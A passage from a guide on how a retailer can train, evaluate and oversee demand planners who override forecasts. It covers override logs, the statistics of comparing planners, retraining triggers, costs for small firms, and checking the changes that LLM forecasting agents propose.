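The software calculates the size and direction of the change, so the planner fills in only the new figure, the reason and the evidence. The list of reasons is short and includes "hunch" and "the last forecast was wrong", which Fildes and Goodwin name among planners' reasons. If the list offered only respectable reasons, planners would choose one and the log would be useless for training.

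An override log doesn't show the faulty forecasts that planners accepted, so each month the manager also reviews the 20 largest errors in forecasts that nobody changed and judges whether anyone could have known they were wrong. Each week, each planner also estimates demand for five random products before the software shows the forecasts. After a year, the retailer has 260 first estimates per planner and can measure how much planners rely on the forecasts at work as well as in a test.

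The manager will want to compare planners' forecast value added, but a few weeks of data are not enough. Suppose one planner's overrides reduce the forecast error by 2 percentage points on average in the long run, while another's make no difference. The effect of a single override varies much more than that, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each planner makes ten overrides a week. After four weeks, the difference between their averages has a standard error of:

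> 20 × √(2/40) = 4.5 points

This is more than twice the true difference. The planner whose overrides make no difference will therefore often look better:

| Period | Overrides per planner | Chance that the less skilled planner looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 33% |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 13% |
| 52 weeks | 520 | 5% |

The manager would need about 1,570 overrides from each planner to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Collecting them would take three years, and by then the model would probably have changed. If all 12 planners were equally unskilled, the best would still average about +5 points over four weeks and the worst about −5. These calculations assume independent results, and the manager would need even more data if one event affects many products.

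Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reached a similar conclusion by simulating forecasts of yes-or-no events. A perfect forecaster lost about 24% of 50-question contests to one whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

Hospitals have the same problem when they compare results. *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis* notes that the order in a league table can change a lot from year to year, and that even the extreme results may be due to chance. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* describes the funnel plot as an alternative. For this retailer, the plot would show each planner's average against their number of overrides, with limits that narrow as that number grows. A planner whose results match the benchmark has a 5% chance of falling outside the limits. With 12 such planners, the chance that at least one does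 is 46%. A result outside the limits is therefore a reason to look at the planner's cases, not proof of poor work.

The manager can learn sooner which reasons for overriding are good, because all 12 planners contribute data. The team makes 3,120 overrides in half a year. If a third of them cite a missing promotion, the average effect of overrides made for that reason has a standard error of only 0.6 points. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also recommend reporting results by reason and difficulty rather than simply ranking reviewers.

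### Step 6: Set triggers for retraining and rules for escalation

The retailer sets five triggers for retraining its staff.

| Trigger | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model owner updates the list of weak spots, and planners practise on ten cases that the two versions forecast differently | Evidence that weak spots change between models; the number of cases is a judgement |
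| Fewer than 70% of outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges for three weeks | The model owner investigates, and planners get training if they need to use the forecasts differently | Judgement |
| New role, or three months away from the job | The person takes the full test before changing forecasts alone | Judgement |
| Overrides for a common reason don't help over six months | The team practises on past cases of that kind | Judgement |
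| Three months after the course | Planners take a short test, and the results decide when they need a refresher | Judgement: no trial supports a particular interval |

The second trigger doesn't automatically lead to a course. Kazemzadeh and Naderi treat drift, a change in the model's data or performance, as a reason to investigate and don't recommend a universal threshold. They also warn that errors calculated from incomplete sales records can look reassuringly low, so the model owner waits for the final figures.

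Planners also need time to think. Each is responsible for 500 forecasts, and spending two minutes on every one would take almost 17 hours a week. The software therefore selects 60 for each planner, which is two hours' work. It gives priority to forecasts with wide ranges, those in areas where the model is known to be weak, and those for products that sell in large quantities. Planners can still open any other forecast if they learn something about the product.

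*A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* reports that Kraft Heinz measures the share of forecasts that nobody adjusts. The article recommends this measure as an incentive for data scientists to improve their models. It would be a poor target for planners, because they could meet it by accepting faulty forecasts.

A planner can raise a forecast by up to 30% or lower it by up to 50% without asking anyone. The manager decides on larger changes by noon on Tuesday, and if they don't, the planner's figure stands. The limits are judgements, but Fildes and colleagues found that increases were more likely than decreases to make forecasts worse, which supports the stricter limit on increases. A planner who doubts a forecast but can't estimate a better one can ask a colleague or postpone the decision. If planners override forecasts three times in a month because of the same fault, the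 model owner has five working days to explain what will be done about it.

### What the scheme costs a small firm

The scheme takes the retailer roughly 230 hours in the first year, or 19 per planner. The model owner needs 60 hours to prepare the cases, the 12 planners spend 96 hours on the course and 24 on the test, and filling in the log takes about 52 hours if each override takes 30 seconds to log. A firm with two planners would still need the 60 hours of preparation, so its total would be about 89 hours, or 44 per planner.

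A small firm could save money by asking its software supplier for test cases and a list of weak spots, then adding a few examples of its own. It could also drop the comparison of individual planners, since with two planners the manager can discuss the overrides directly. It shouldn't cut the test to ten cases, because a planner might then have only three chances to show self-reliance.

If the firm can run only one part of the scheme, it should probably keep the log. A spreadsheet with the original forecast, the changed forecast, the reason for the change and the actual sales is enough. The firm can build a test from these records later, as long as it saves each original forecast before somebody overwrites it.

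### Using the log to punish people

Tying bonuses to value added gives planners a reason to protect their scores. The safest way to do that is to leave every forecast alone, because a planner who changes nothing has a value added of zero. Ruth, who already follows the model too readily, would then have even less reason to speak up. Other planners might choose only easy products or invent better reasons for their hunches.

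The retailer therefore uses the log for coaching and keeps it out of pay and disciplinary decisions, except in cases of deliberate falsification, such as citing an email that doesn't exist. Managers discuss individual averages only after a year, and planners can see everything the log contains about them. The reported pressure on naviHealth's staff shows why an employer might want to keep such a log out of pay and discipline, but no trial described earlier tested this rule, so it is a judgement.

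Under this rule, a planner who is poor at the job may go unnoticed in the log for a long time. The 40-case test is a better way to find that planner, since everyone faces the same cases.

### When language-model agents propose the changes

Some companies are now building agents to do part of the planner's job. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes one from the travel company Trip.com. A forecasting model produces a baseline that the agent can't alter. The agent looks up holidays and past sales, then proposes changes in a separate column, with evidence and a confidence score for each.

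On one Chinese air route, the baseline forecast for the 2026 Spring Festival had an average error of 263%. The agent's changes reduced this to 33%. Prophet, a standard forecasting method that was given the holiday dates, had an error of 156%. However, over a 126-day period with four holidays, the agent's average error, measured in tickets, was about the same as Prophet's. The gains came mainly during the holidays, when the baseline was worst.

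If the retailer adopted such an agent, planners would spend less time thinking of changes and more time checking the evidence for them. For New Year 2026, Trip.com's agent cut the forecast by 40% after comparing one holiday with one ordinary day from the previous year. The error over the holiday was less than 5%, but a planner should notice that two days are little evidence. For the three-day Qingming holiday, the agent corrected only one day, and the average error remained 29%.

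Planners could easily misread the agent's confidence scores. Its instructions assign 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece and 0.3 when the only basis is an instruction from the user. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the change has a 70% chance of being right. The low score for user instructions guards against hunches, but it also gives little weight to what a planner has just learned from a customer. The retailer should let planners attach evidence to such information and have the agent treat it differently from a guess.

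Agents can also share planners' bad habits. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model. In one set-up, it moved its next order towards the latest demand at least 82.5% of the time, while people mostly left their orders unchanged. Newer models may be more careful. In Baek and colleagues' inventory game, a language model first treated a jump in demand as a possible one-off and waited for another period before concluding that demand had shifted. The advice human players gave the model varied in quality. One usefully told it that blazers sell better in autumn and winter, while another suggested skipping a week's order just because demand had fallen sharply.

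The retailer would need to check that the agent improves its forecasts. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasting models. The review cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models are more promising when the relevant information is in text, such as an email about a promotion.

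The log should therefore keep the baseline forecast, the agent's proposal and the planner's final entry. Suppose the baseline is 1,000 cases, the agent proposes 1,350, the planner enters 1,400 and customers buy 1,250. The errors are 20%, 8% and 12%, so the agent cut the error by 12 points and the planner raised it by 4. If the log kept only the baseline and the final entry, the planner would get credit for cutting the error by 8 points. Xu and colleagues would also have the retailer check whether the agent's changes altered any orders and whether those orders turned out better.

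Planners should open the agent's sources as well as read its reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This was a correlation, so it doesn't prove that checking evidence makes people more careful.

Written summaries can move planners further from the evidence. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system for a car manufacturer in which language models write reports on error measures and unusual results for technical users, and on risks, opportunities and recommended actions for business users. A planner needs both, because a recommended action is hard to judge without knowing how often similar forecasts have been wrong.

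The retailer would also have to change the 40-case test. Planners would still write their own estimate first, so that the retailer could tell whether they were judging the agent's proposal or merely approving it. They would then see the proposal and its sources. Some proposals would contain a fault, such as citing a real promotion that the baseline already includes or using last year's sales from the wrong holiday week.
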